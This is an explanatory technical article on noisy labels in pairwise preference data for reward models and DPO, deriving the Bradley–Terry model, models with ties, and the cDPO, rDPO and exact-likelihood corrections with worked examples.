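# Noise that varies from pair to pair in learning from pairwise preferences

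## What is a wrong label in a pairwise comparison?

Developers of AI language models use human preferences to shape how a model answers when nobody can write down a checkable right answer, such as how much detail to give, what tone to take, and when to decline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they tune the language model to produce responses that earn high scores. The preferences usually come as choices between two responses, since people find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to grade one text alone.

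Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" One response is "Six minutes for a runny yolk, ten for a firm one." The other is "Ten minutes should do it." An annotator picks the first. The record of this choice, called a pair or comparison, consists of the prompt, the two responses, and a label marking the one the annotator preferred. Public datasets hold from about ten thousand pairs to well over a hundred thousand. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major ones carry a single label per pair, either because only one person labeled it or because the publishers merged several people's labels into one.

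### From labels to a loss

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Fitting it to labels requires a rule that turns rewards into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write y⁺ for the response that the label calls better and y⁻ for the other one. The probability of the reported label is then

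p = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The probability depends only on this margin, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives about 73%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. Some inconsistent choices are therefore expected under the formula, most of all between responses with similar rewards.

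Training fits rewards that make the reported labels probable by minimising the average of −log p over all pairs, where p is the probability the model gives to a pair's reported label. A label with a probability of 95% contributes a −log p of about 0.05 to this average, and one with a probability of 5% contributes about 3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the tuning step of the older procedure, which maximises reward while penalising the language model for drifting away from a fixed earlier version of itself, the reference model. Call the trained model π, the reference model π₀ and the strength of the penalty β. The best possible π for a given reward has a known form:

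π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin. What remains is the implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

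−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] ).

The effect of a wrong label is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction in which one pair pushes the model during training. For DPO the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p) · β · ( ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ).

The term in brackets gives the direction of the update, which makes y⁺ more probable and y⁻ less probable. The factor 1 − p is the weight on the pair. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 1/2. Later the weights differ, so that a pair has weight 0.1 if the model gives its label a probability of 90%, and weight 0.9 if the model gives it only 10%.

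This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. But the better the model has learned a preference from other pairs, the lower the probability it assigns to a mistaken label, and the more strongly that label pushes it away from what it learned. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to DPO, and it applies equally to an ordinary reward model, whose loss produces the same weighting.

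### Slips, near ties and disagreements

People who write about noisy preference data use "noise" to mean at least three different things, and the egg example can show all of them.

An annotator may prefer the first response but click on the second by accident, or may misread one of them. The annotator would correct such a slip if asked. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used this idea to identify errors in a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators gave labels with explanations, and later approved or rejected what they had written. A label counted as an error only if the annotators rejected every explanation they had written for it.

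The two responses may also be about equally good, which is a near tie. If both had given "ten minutes" in slightly different words, the annotator would still have had to choose, and either label would be defensible.

The last case is a disagreement between people with different tastes. One annotator wants the runny-yolk option explained, and another wants the shortest usable answer. Their labels contradict each other, but each annotator has correctly reported their own preference.

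A flip is a label that is the opposite of the preference the annotator would express without error. By this strict definition, only the slip is a flip. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "noise" for mistakes and unclear instructions and "signal" for disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience.

Plain annotation errors seem to cause only a minority of the disagreements between annotators. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators chose opposite responses in about 39% of its pairs, after excluding pairs where everyone had only a slight preference or none. An analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, to annotation error.

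The definition of a flip does not cover annotators who have no preference, because there is no error-free preference for the label to reverse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that someone gives only because the task requires one. They argue that such answers are common enough on value-laden questions to matter. In their analysis of two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

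Most training methods cannot tell these apart because they use only one label per pair. Suppose a reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, but the label marks the second as the winner. The cause could be a slip, an annotator with a minority taste, or a close call that happened to go the less likely way. Asking the same person again would help to separate slips from stable tastes, and asking other people would show how far tastes differ, but few datasets include both kinds of repeat label.

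The noise rates that papers quote can include more than labelling slips. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy pairs at 20–40%, and later papers repeat the range. The figure comes from counting how often labels from crowd workers, AI judges or reward models differ from a reference such as expert opinion, so it includes near ties and differences of taste as well as slips. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. If 48% of the labels were slips, they would be barely better than coin tosses, so much of what the program flagged is probably something else.

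### Uniform and instance-dependent noise

The flip rate, written ε, is the probability that a label is a flip. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation as two stages. First the annotator forms a preference, which follows the Bradley–Terry model. Then something outside that preference, such as distraction, reverses the label with probability ε. If q is the chance that the annotator would choose a given response without error, the chance that the dataset reports that choice is

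(1 − ε) q + ε (1 − q).

With q at 90% and a flip rate of 20%, the dataset reports the choice 74% of the time.

Noise is uniform when every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the prompt and responses. Liang and colleagues adopt this as the standard assumption, and corrections that use a single flip rate for the whole dataset, such as cDPO and rDPO, also rely on it. Work on image classification often lets the error rate depend on the true class, to allow for annotators who mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. Liang and colleagues point out that this refinement adds nothing for pairs, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and swapping them turns one label into the other.

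Noise is instance-dependent when ε varies with the pair. Pan and colleagues define it for ratings of single responses, as the probability that the recorded rating differs from the true one given the text. The same definition applies to comparisons, with the prompt and both responses in place of the text. It doesn't specify which properties of a pair affect ε, so those have to be found by measurement.

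The most obvious possible reason that noise varies from pair to pair is that the two responses are closer in some pairs than in others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Differences of taste between people cannot explain this result, because each person is compared only with themselves. But there were only 75 repeats, so the 15-point gap could be chance.

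Length can strongly affect which document people choose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal work at different levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare the results. The document intended to be better was almost always longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 such pairs again. The share of choices going to the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the intended quality levels are correct, more than half of the new labels were wrong. But a longer document can contain more useful analysis, so some of the lawyers who changed their minds may have been right.

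Labels from AI judges also vary, even when the pair stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) re-ran two small OpenAI models on 29 tasks and found that each reversed about 14% of its verdicts on average. A uniform rate of 14% would describe most questions poorly, because the verdict never changed on many of them and was close to a coin toss on others. The unstable questions were concentrated in coding, writing and reasoning.

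### What a higher flip rate costs

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how much wrong labels hurt a language model. Their models are small and old, but papers on noisy preferences still cite the result, often inaccurately.

The researchers needed to know which labels were wrong, so they trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its ranking as the truth. A smaller language model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters) then wrote several responses to each prompt for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. Simulated annotators labelled pairs of these responses with a chosen share of errors, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on the labels. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the large reward model ranked the trained model's response above the response from the same model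 before DPO.

Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, where the win rate was above 50%, and was harmful only when the labels were completely random.

Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues cite this study for the claim that a 10% increase in noise can lower performance by 30%. The abstract gives both figures in percentage points, and they describe the part of the curve where performance falls fastest. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% makes the labels purely random. These results suggest that raising it from 15% to 25% would lower performance by less than ten points. The results also depend on what counts as a wrong label. Gao and colleagues count every departure from the large reward model's ranking as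 an error, even when the two responses score almost the same.

The researchers also compared three kinds of noise, each from a different simulated annotator. One annotator flipped labels at a uniform rate. The other two made most of their mistakes on close pairs, one by choosing at random with Bradley–Terry odds and the other by adding random errors to the rewards before ranking. At equal flip rates, all three did about the same damage to plain DPO. The researchers then tried keeping only the pairs that the large reward model scored clearly apart. This didn't help with uniform flips, because clear pairs were flipped as often as close ones. With the other two kinds of noise, it raised the win rate at every flip rate they tried, even though it discarded more than half of the data. The filter had an advantage that no real project has, because it used the same reward model that defined the right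 answers. None of the simulated annotators made mistakes that depended on length or style.

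## How much noise near ties does the Bradley–Terry model already include?

A label can favour the worse response even if the annotator made no mistake. This happens with Gao and colleagues' simulated annotator, which chose between responses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this noise, and any correction for wrong labels is an addition to the model.

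### Where the randomness comes from

Economists derive the same formula from random utility theory. In this theory, an annotator's impression of a response equals its reward plus a random error, which covers mood, a skimmed sentence and anything else the reward leaves out. The annotator picks the response that makes the better impression.

Let Δ be the true reward gap, the first response's reward minus the second's. We assume that the two errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a single hump and a long right tail. The probability that such an error is below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL justify this choice on the grounds that the largest of many independent random influences roughly follows a Gumbel distribution.

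Bierlaire, in *Theoretical foundations*, gets from there to the choice probability in a few lines. Hold the first response's error fixed at t. The annotator picks the first response if the second one's error is below Δ + t, which has probability exp(−K·exp(−t)), with K = exp(−Δ). Multiplying this by the density of the first error and adding up over all values of t gives

P(first chosen) = ∫ exp(−t) · exp( −(1 + K) · exp(−t) ) dt = 1 / (1 + K) = σ(Δ).

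The Bradley–Terry model implies that an annotator picks the worse response with probability σ(−|Δ|). At a gap of |Δ| = 0.2, for example, this probability is 45%.

These errors can make up a large share of a dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless annotator would have given. This share depends on how far apart the rewards are, so it does not carry over to human data. But even though the simulation added no flips to the model's labels, the share falls within the 20–40% range that papers quote as the noise rate of preference datasets.

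The randomness can also come from who does the labelling. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability as the share of people who would prefer one response to the other. Every annotator could then be perfectly consistent, and σ(−|Δ|) would be the share of people in the minority.

### Normal errors and the noise scale

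The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 with normally distributed errors. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives its choice probability, which is equivalent to

P(first chosen) = Φ( Δ / √(v₁² + v₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and v₁ and v₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. If the denominator is about 1.7, this curve stays within one percentage point of the logistic one everywhere. The relative difference is large only for very easy pairs. At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts one wrong choice in 400 and the normal curve about one in 5,000. For near ties, it hardly matters which distribution the errors follow.

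The size of the errors matters more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case in which the noisy score difference follows a logistic distribution centred on the reward gap Δ, with a scale of 1. With a scale of s, the probability of choosing the better response becomes σ(Δ/s). For a gap of about 2.2, doubling the scale from 1 to 2 lowers this probability from 90% to 75%.

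The noise scale can't be estimated from choices alone because, according to the slides from EPFL, multiplying every utility, including its error, by the same positive number changes no choice. Setting the scale to 1 is therefore a convention, and noisier annotators produce smaller fitted rewards. This is harmless as long as one scale holds for the whole dataset. A later section covers scales that differ between prompts or responses.

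### What a flip adds

The table compares the effect of a 20% flip rate on the Bradley–Terry probabilities, calculated using the earlier formula for flips, with the effect of doubling the noise scale. Each entry is the share of labels that favour the better response.

| True gap | Bradley–Terry alone | With 20% flips | With the scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 52% |
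| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 82% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

Label flips barely affect close pairs, because the labels on those pairs are already nearly random. On easy pairs, flips make at least 20% of the labels wrong, however obvious the better response is. With a larger noise scale, the error rate instead keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. Up to a gap of 1, the two kinds of noise are almost impossible to tell apart.

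A flip rate therefore matters mostly on easy pairs, even though annotators make most of their wrong choices on close ones. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for wrong choices on close pairs, so a developer who assigned those pairs a high flip rate to explain the errors would count them twice.

The mistake can severely inflate the fitted reward gap. Suppose annotators choose the better response 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, as the model predicts, and the developer enters the remaining 45% as the flip rate. The corrected loss then fits the preference probability that would produce 55% after 45% of the labels are flipped. That probability is 100%, which requires an infinite reward gap. Even a flip rate of 20% raises the fitted gap from 0.2 to 0.34.

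Annotators may make more mistakes on close pairs, for instance because comparing two long and similar answers is tiring. In that case, only the errors beyond σ(−|Δ|) belong in the flip rate, and they are hard to measure. At a gap of 0.2, a 20% flip rate lowers the share of correct labels by two percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 5,000 labels on pairs known to have this gap.

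### Why DPO can still overfit close pairs

Gao and colleagues found that DPO did better without near ties, even when the simulated annotator followed Bradley–Terry odds exactly. This is surprising because, if the Bradley–Terry model already allows for near ties, throwing them away should only lose information.

One possible reason is that each pair usually has only one label. If 100 people judged a pair and 55 chose the first response, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(55/45), or about 0.2, which is the true gap. With a single label, the observed share is 100% for whichever response that person chose, so the loss −log σ(margin) keeps falling however large the margin gets.

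Azar and colleagues show what this means for DPO. For a pair in which a share p of the labels favour y⁺, the best trained model π satisfies

π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) = π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β),

where π₀ is again the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. If the true share is 80%, the last factor is 4^(1/β), and a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference. If the only label makes p look like 100%, the factor is infinite for every β. The losing response gets a probability of zero, and the penalty has no effect. A few more labels would not reliably prevent this, since three people would all agree 52% of the time.

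Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which DPO in effect maximises. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

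( m − 1/2 )²,

where m is the implicit reward margin. Beyond 1/2, a larger margin raises the loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites IPO as a classification problem in which every reported label has the same target probability, σ(1/2), or about 62%.

The evidence in the original paper comes from toy problems. In one, there were three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs. DPO put all its probability on the response that won both its comparisons, however strong the penalty, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong. In another, four responses had preferences that partly ran in a circle. With a weak penalty, DPO favoured a response that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to two others, whereas IPO favoured the one that beat every rival. The paper leaves language models to future work.

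The argument is weaker for real language models. The result of zero probability assumes that training runs until the loss can fall no further, but developers usually stop much earlier. It also assumes that the model can fit each pair separately, but all pairs share the same weights. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early helps. They also think separate reward models avoid the worst of the problem because, in practice, training never pushes their rewards far enough to fit every label.

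Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what DPO does with near ties. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near tie, with the higher-scoring one labelled as the winner. When the researchers trained on equal numbers of clear pairs and near ties, the margins on near ties stayed close to zero instead of growing as Azar and colleagues warn, perhaps because those labels had no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

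The overconfidence appeared when DPO was trained on clear pairs alone. It then gave most new near ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Their margins had a standard deviation of 13 at the weakest penalty, compared with 5 when training had included near ties. But including near ties also made the translations worse. Dropping close pairs, as Gao and colleagues did, can therefore improve a model's output while still leaving the model with extreme preference probabilities for responses that are equally good.

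IPO limits this overconfidence, but it uses the same target margin of 1/2 for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this is too high for pairs with a smaller true gap and too low for pairs with a larger one. A pair with a true gap of 0.2 gets a target 2.5 times that size, in the direction of its one label, whether or not that label is right. The target can also be too small to correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model strongly favours the losing response, the trained model can reach IPO's target exactly and still rank the pair wrongly.

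### Giving ties their own probability

Some datasets let annotators say that two responses are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, but statisticians extended it to include them more than fifty years ago.

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that people cannot notice differences below some threshold α. They report a tie when the difference in their impressions is smaller than that. The probabilities are

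- first response wins: σ(Δ − α)
- second response wins: σ(−Δ − α)
- tie: whatever remains.

Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With a parameter ν that controls how common ties are,

- first response wins: 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν · exp(−Δ/2))
- tie: 2ν · exp(−Δ/2) times the probability above.

If a developer discards the ties, Davidson's model implies that the remaining labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while Rao and Kupper's implies that they are less noisy than Bradley–Terry predicts. For example, at a gap of 3, with the threshold set so that equally good responses tie half the time, 98% of the remaining labels favour the better response under Rao and Kupper's model, compared with 95% under Bradley–Terry.

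Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO, with parameters chosen so that equal responses tie half the time. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss for a recorded win is −log σ(m − α), which is the DPO loss with a target margin of α. For a recorded tie, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero, so training pulls the two implicit rewards together, which ordinary DPO never does.

They tried this on translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. Treating near ties as ties avoided the harm caused by training on them as ordinary pairs. Output quality was about the same as for DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the models stayed closer to the reference model. The Rao–Kupper version was also better at telling wins from ties in new translation pairs, classifying 73% correctly, compared with 60% for DPO trained on clear pairs. The gain came entirely from ties, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%,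 while accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. The ties came from automatic scores and, for the summaries, from DPO's own margins, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles ties that people report.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the Rao–Kupper form with a smaller threshold of 0.5, at which equal responses tie about a quarter of the time. They drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and counted pairs with identical scores as ties. In one example, two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but a widely used version of the dataset marks one as the winner.

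The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets with up to 30% ties. Their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on new pairs from UltraFeedback and on a separate benchmark. But it also beat DPO when the training data contained no ties. In that case the loss is the DPO loss with a target margin of 0.5, so at least part of the improvement does not come from modelling ties.

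These methods need datasets that record ties, but developers often discard the ties. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, removed ties before training, which eliminated about 6% of the records in HelpSteer3 and 22% in HelpSteer2. PLC-DPO, a method described later, also includes a tie state.

### Does real agreement follow the logistic curve?

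Everything above assumes the Bradley–Terry curve is right, but there is little direct evidence for it. Repeat judgements give a rough idea of the amount of noise but not of its shape. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had called one response "much better". If each judgement was independent and all these pairs were equally hard, a person would pick the favoured response about 85% of the time. Either a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.7 or an obvious winner with a 15% flip rate would explain this.

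Khorasani and colleagues asked whether stronger preferences are more reproducible. Annotators in HelpSteer3 rate how strongly they prefer a response on a scale from 1 to 3. The researchers set aside one annotator's judgement of a pair, kept the pair only if the other annotators agreed on the winner, and checked whether the judgement they had set aside matched. The judgements matched in 96.35% of cases when the other annotators' average strength was 1.5 or lower, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

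Agreement therefore rises with strength, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. However, the researchers note that the test does not check calibration, because the true reward gaps are unknown. Keeping only pairs on which the other annotators agreed also favours easy pairs. It is also suspicious that almost 4,000 judgements contain no disagreement at all. If the publishers had removed ratings more than two points from the others, the data would show this pattern however often annotators made mistakes.

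*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a stricter test, which needs at least three responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Reward gaps of 3, 3 and 6 satisfy this, even if the noise scale doubles. With a 20% flip rate, the log-odds become 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, so the first two no longer add up to the third. The test could therefore distinguish a floor on the error rate from a larger noise scale. It could not show that the rewards measure quality, because labels that reflect a consistent taste for concise answers would also pass.

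Current datasets are almost useless for this test, which needs many labels per pair and pairs that form a loop. Khorasani and colleagues found one prompt with such a loop among the 22,756 in the HelpSteer3 training data, and none in HelpSteer2.

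## What do corrections with one flip rate do to each pair?

DPO treats every label as correct. The simplest correction assumes that all labels flip with the same probability ε and builds this rate into the loss. The three main ways to do this give very different weights to a label that disagrees with the model's ranking.

### Three losses

Let m be the implicit reward margin and p = σ(m) the model's probability for the reported label. The DPO loss for the pair is −log p. The formulas below also hold for a separate reward model, with its own margin in place of the implicit one.

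The most direct correction puts p into the earlier formula for flips and takes minus the logarithm of the result:

exact likelihood: −log( (1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p) ).

The idea is older than language models. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) cites several papers that adapt logistic regression to misclassified data, including one by Copas from 1988.

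Conservative DPO, or cDPO, comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It uses label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. A share 1 − ε of the label goes to the reported winner and a share ε to the other response:

cDPO: −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it, and then rescales the result:

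rDPO: [ −(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted this formula from a 2013 method for ordinary classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, had looked for a loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose the flip rate is 20%, and let A be the DPO loss on the correct label and B the DPO loss on the reversed one. The rDPO loss is (0.8A − 0.2B)/0.6 if the dataset reports the correct label and (0.8B − 0.2A)/0.6 if it reports a flip. The average is

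0.8 · (0.8A − 0.2B)/0.6 + 0.2 · (0.8B − 0.2A)/0.6 = (0.64A − 0.04A)/0.6 = A.

The terms with B cancel, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased. According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, this method is known as "backward" correction in multiclass classification. The exact likelihood corresponds to "forward" correction.

### What a model learns from many labels

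In the earlier example, annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time, but a 20% flip rate lowers its reported share to 74%. If the pair had a very large number of labels, the model would learn the following preferences.

| Loss | Learned preference | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |
| Exact likelihood | 90% | 2.20 |

DPO reproduces the reported frequency of 0.74. The exact likelihood and rDPO recover the true preference because both in effect invert the flip formula: (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

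cDPO's result is further from the truth than DPO's. The flips have already reversed 20% of the choices in the data, and smoothing then gives the reverse of each recorded choice a weight of 20%, so the result is 0.8 · 74% + 0.2 · 26%, or about 64%. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive the same formula for label smoothing in general.

One reason people regard cDPO as a correction for flips is that its loss is an upper bound on the exact one. The exact loss is −log of the average of p and 1 − p, with weights 1 − ε and ε, while cDPO averages −log p and −log(1 − p) with the same weights. Because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the exact loss is never larger than the cDPO loss.

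The cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, but the two can have their lowest points at different values of p. They are equal only at p = 50%. At p = 90%, the exact loss is 0.30 and the cDPO loss is 0.54, and the gap grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Minimising the cDPO loss therefore gives a preference closer to 50% than minimising the exact loss does.

This bias leaves the winner of each pair unchanged as long as every pair has the same flip rate, below 50%, but it shrinks the differences between pairs. With a flip rate of 20%, a unanimous preference comes out as 80% under DPO and 68% under cDPO, so obvious wins end up with margins close to those of moderately clear ones.

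Smaller margins also keep the trained model closer to the reference model, which can help when labels are scarce. Huang and colleagues describe smoothing as adding bias to reduce variance. Without smoothing, and if there are no flips, the gradient from one label is correct on average but depends heavily on which response the annotator chose. With 50% smoothing, the gradient is the same whichever response the annotator chose, so it has no variance but carries no information about the preference.

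### What a single label does

The differences are larger for a single label that the model contradicts. The gradients of all these losses have the form given earlier for DPO and differ only in the weight on the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the weights for cDPO and rDPO. Xu and colleagues derive the weight for the exact likelihood, in a version where ε can vary by pair. With a constant ε, the four weights are

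- DPO: 1 − p
- cDPO: (1 − p) − ε
- rDPO: (1 − p) + ε / (1 − 2ε)
- exact likelihood: (1 − p) · (1 − 2ε) p / ( (1 − 2ε) p + ε ).

The table gives their values for a flip rate of 20%.

| Model's probability for the reported label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

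In the top row, where the label is most suspicious, the weight under rDPO is almost six times the weight under the exact likelihood.

The exact likelihood applies Bayes' rule. Before the label arrives, the model gives y⁺ a 10% chance of being the annotator's real choice. A label for y⁺ raises this chance to only 0.8 · 0.1 / 0.26, or about 31%, because a flip is still the more likely explanation. The weight is this increase, 0.21. If the model had started at 1%, the weight would be only 0.03.

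By contrast, rDPO adds the same constant, 0.33 at this flip rate, to the weight of every label, without estimating whether a particular label is a flip. The labels that are least probable under the model have the largest weights under DPO, so they also have the largest under rDPO.

The correction removes the effect of flips only on average. Suppose the model has already learned the right preference of 90% for the earlier pair, and 100 new labels arrive. About 74 agree with the model, and each pushes the preference up with a weight of 0.43, for a total of 32. The other 26 each push it down with a weight of 1.23, which also totals 32, so the preference stays at 90%. Under DPO, the totals are 7 upwards and 23 downwards, so the preference falls until it reaches 74%.

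The exact likelihood also balances, at about 5 in each direction. It does so mostly by weakening the labels that contradict the model, whereas rDPO strengthens all labels, with a much larger relative increase for those that agree with the model.

The cost of rDPO's approach is variance. At a preference of 90%, the DPO loss on a correct label is 0.11. The rDPO loss has the same average, but it is −0.63 when the label is correct and 3.03 when it is a flip. From the formula that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the variance that flips add to the loss is

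ε (1 − ε) m² / (1 − 2ε)²,

which grows with the square of the margin. They treat it as bounded because they assume that margins are bounded. In training, a small batch with more flips than usual can move the model a long way in the wrong direction.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO takes larger steps in the wrong direction on flipped labels, but argue that it still learns faster than DPO and cDPO because correct labels outnumber flips. Part of this speed comes from dividing the loss by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect on ordinary gradient descent as raising the learning rate. Without this division, rDPO's weight on the suspicious label would be 0.74, less than DPO's.

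Under the exact likelihood, if the model is confidently wrong about a pair, a correct label looks like a flip and gets almost no weight, so early mistakes can persist. Natarajan and colleagues show that their correction avoids this for the logistic loss, because the corrected loss stays convex in the model's score. A linear model therefore has no false minima. This guarantee doesn't extend to language models, because their margins are not linear in the parameters.

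### When each pair has only one label

Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so the cancellation in rDPO has to happen across different pairs. This works if the model has to treat similar pairs alike. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can learn every flipped label.

The earlier problem of ever-growing margins becomes worse under rDPO. Under DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks towards zero as its margin grows. At a flip rate of 20%, rDPO's weight never falls below 0.33, and its loss has no lower limit. Training therefore keeps pushing the margin up at an almost constant rate, whether or not the label is correct. Under the exact likelihood, the margin can also grow forever, but the weight shrinks towards zero as it does under DPO.

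cDPO is the only one of the three with a finite target. Its loss for a single label is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 − ε, which is 80% here and corresponds to a margin of 1.39. This makes cDPO similar to IPO, whose target probability of 62% would correspond to smoothing of 38%. So cDPO's bias, a disadvantage when labels are plentiful, can protect against overfitting when each pair has just one.

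Developers can also combine an unbiased correction with a finite target. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their construction works for other losses, including IPO. Applied to the IPO loss (m − 1/2)², it moves the target margin from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.83 at a flip rate of 20%. The higher target makes up for the flips on average, and the loss still rises when the margin exceeds it.

### rDPO's guarantee

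Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model trained with rDPO can fall short of the best possible model. With n labels and d parameters, the shortfall in average reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

1 / (1 − 2ε) · √(d/n).

It therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows, whereas the bias of DPO and cDPO in the example above would remain. rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same bound as DPO on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

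These factors compare upper bounds, and the actual increase in the number of labels needed for a given precision depends on the pair. For the pair with a true preference of 90%, a direct calculation gives about a sixfold increase at a 20% flip rate. Using the exact likelihood takes just as many labels, because with repeated labels on one pair it gives the same estimate as rDPO.

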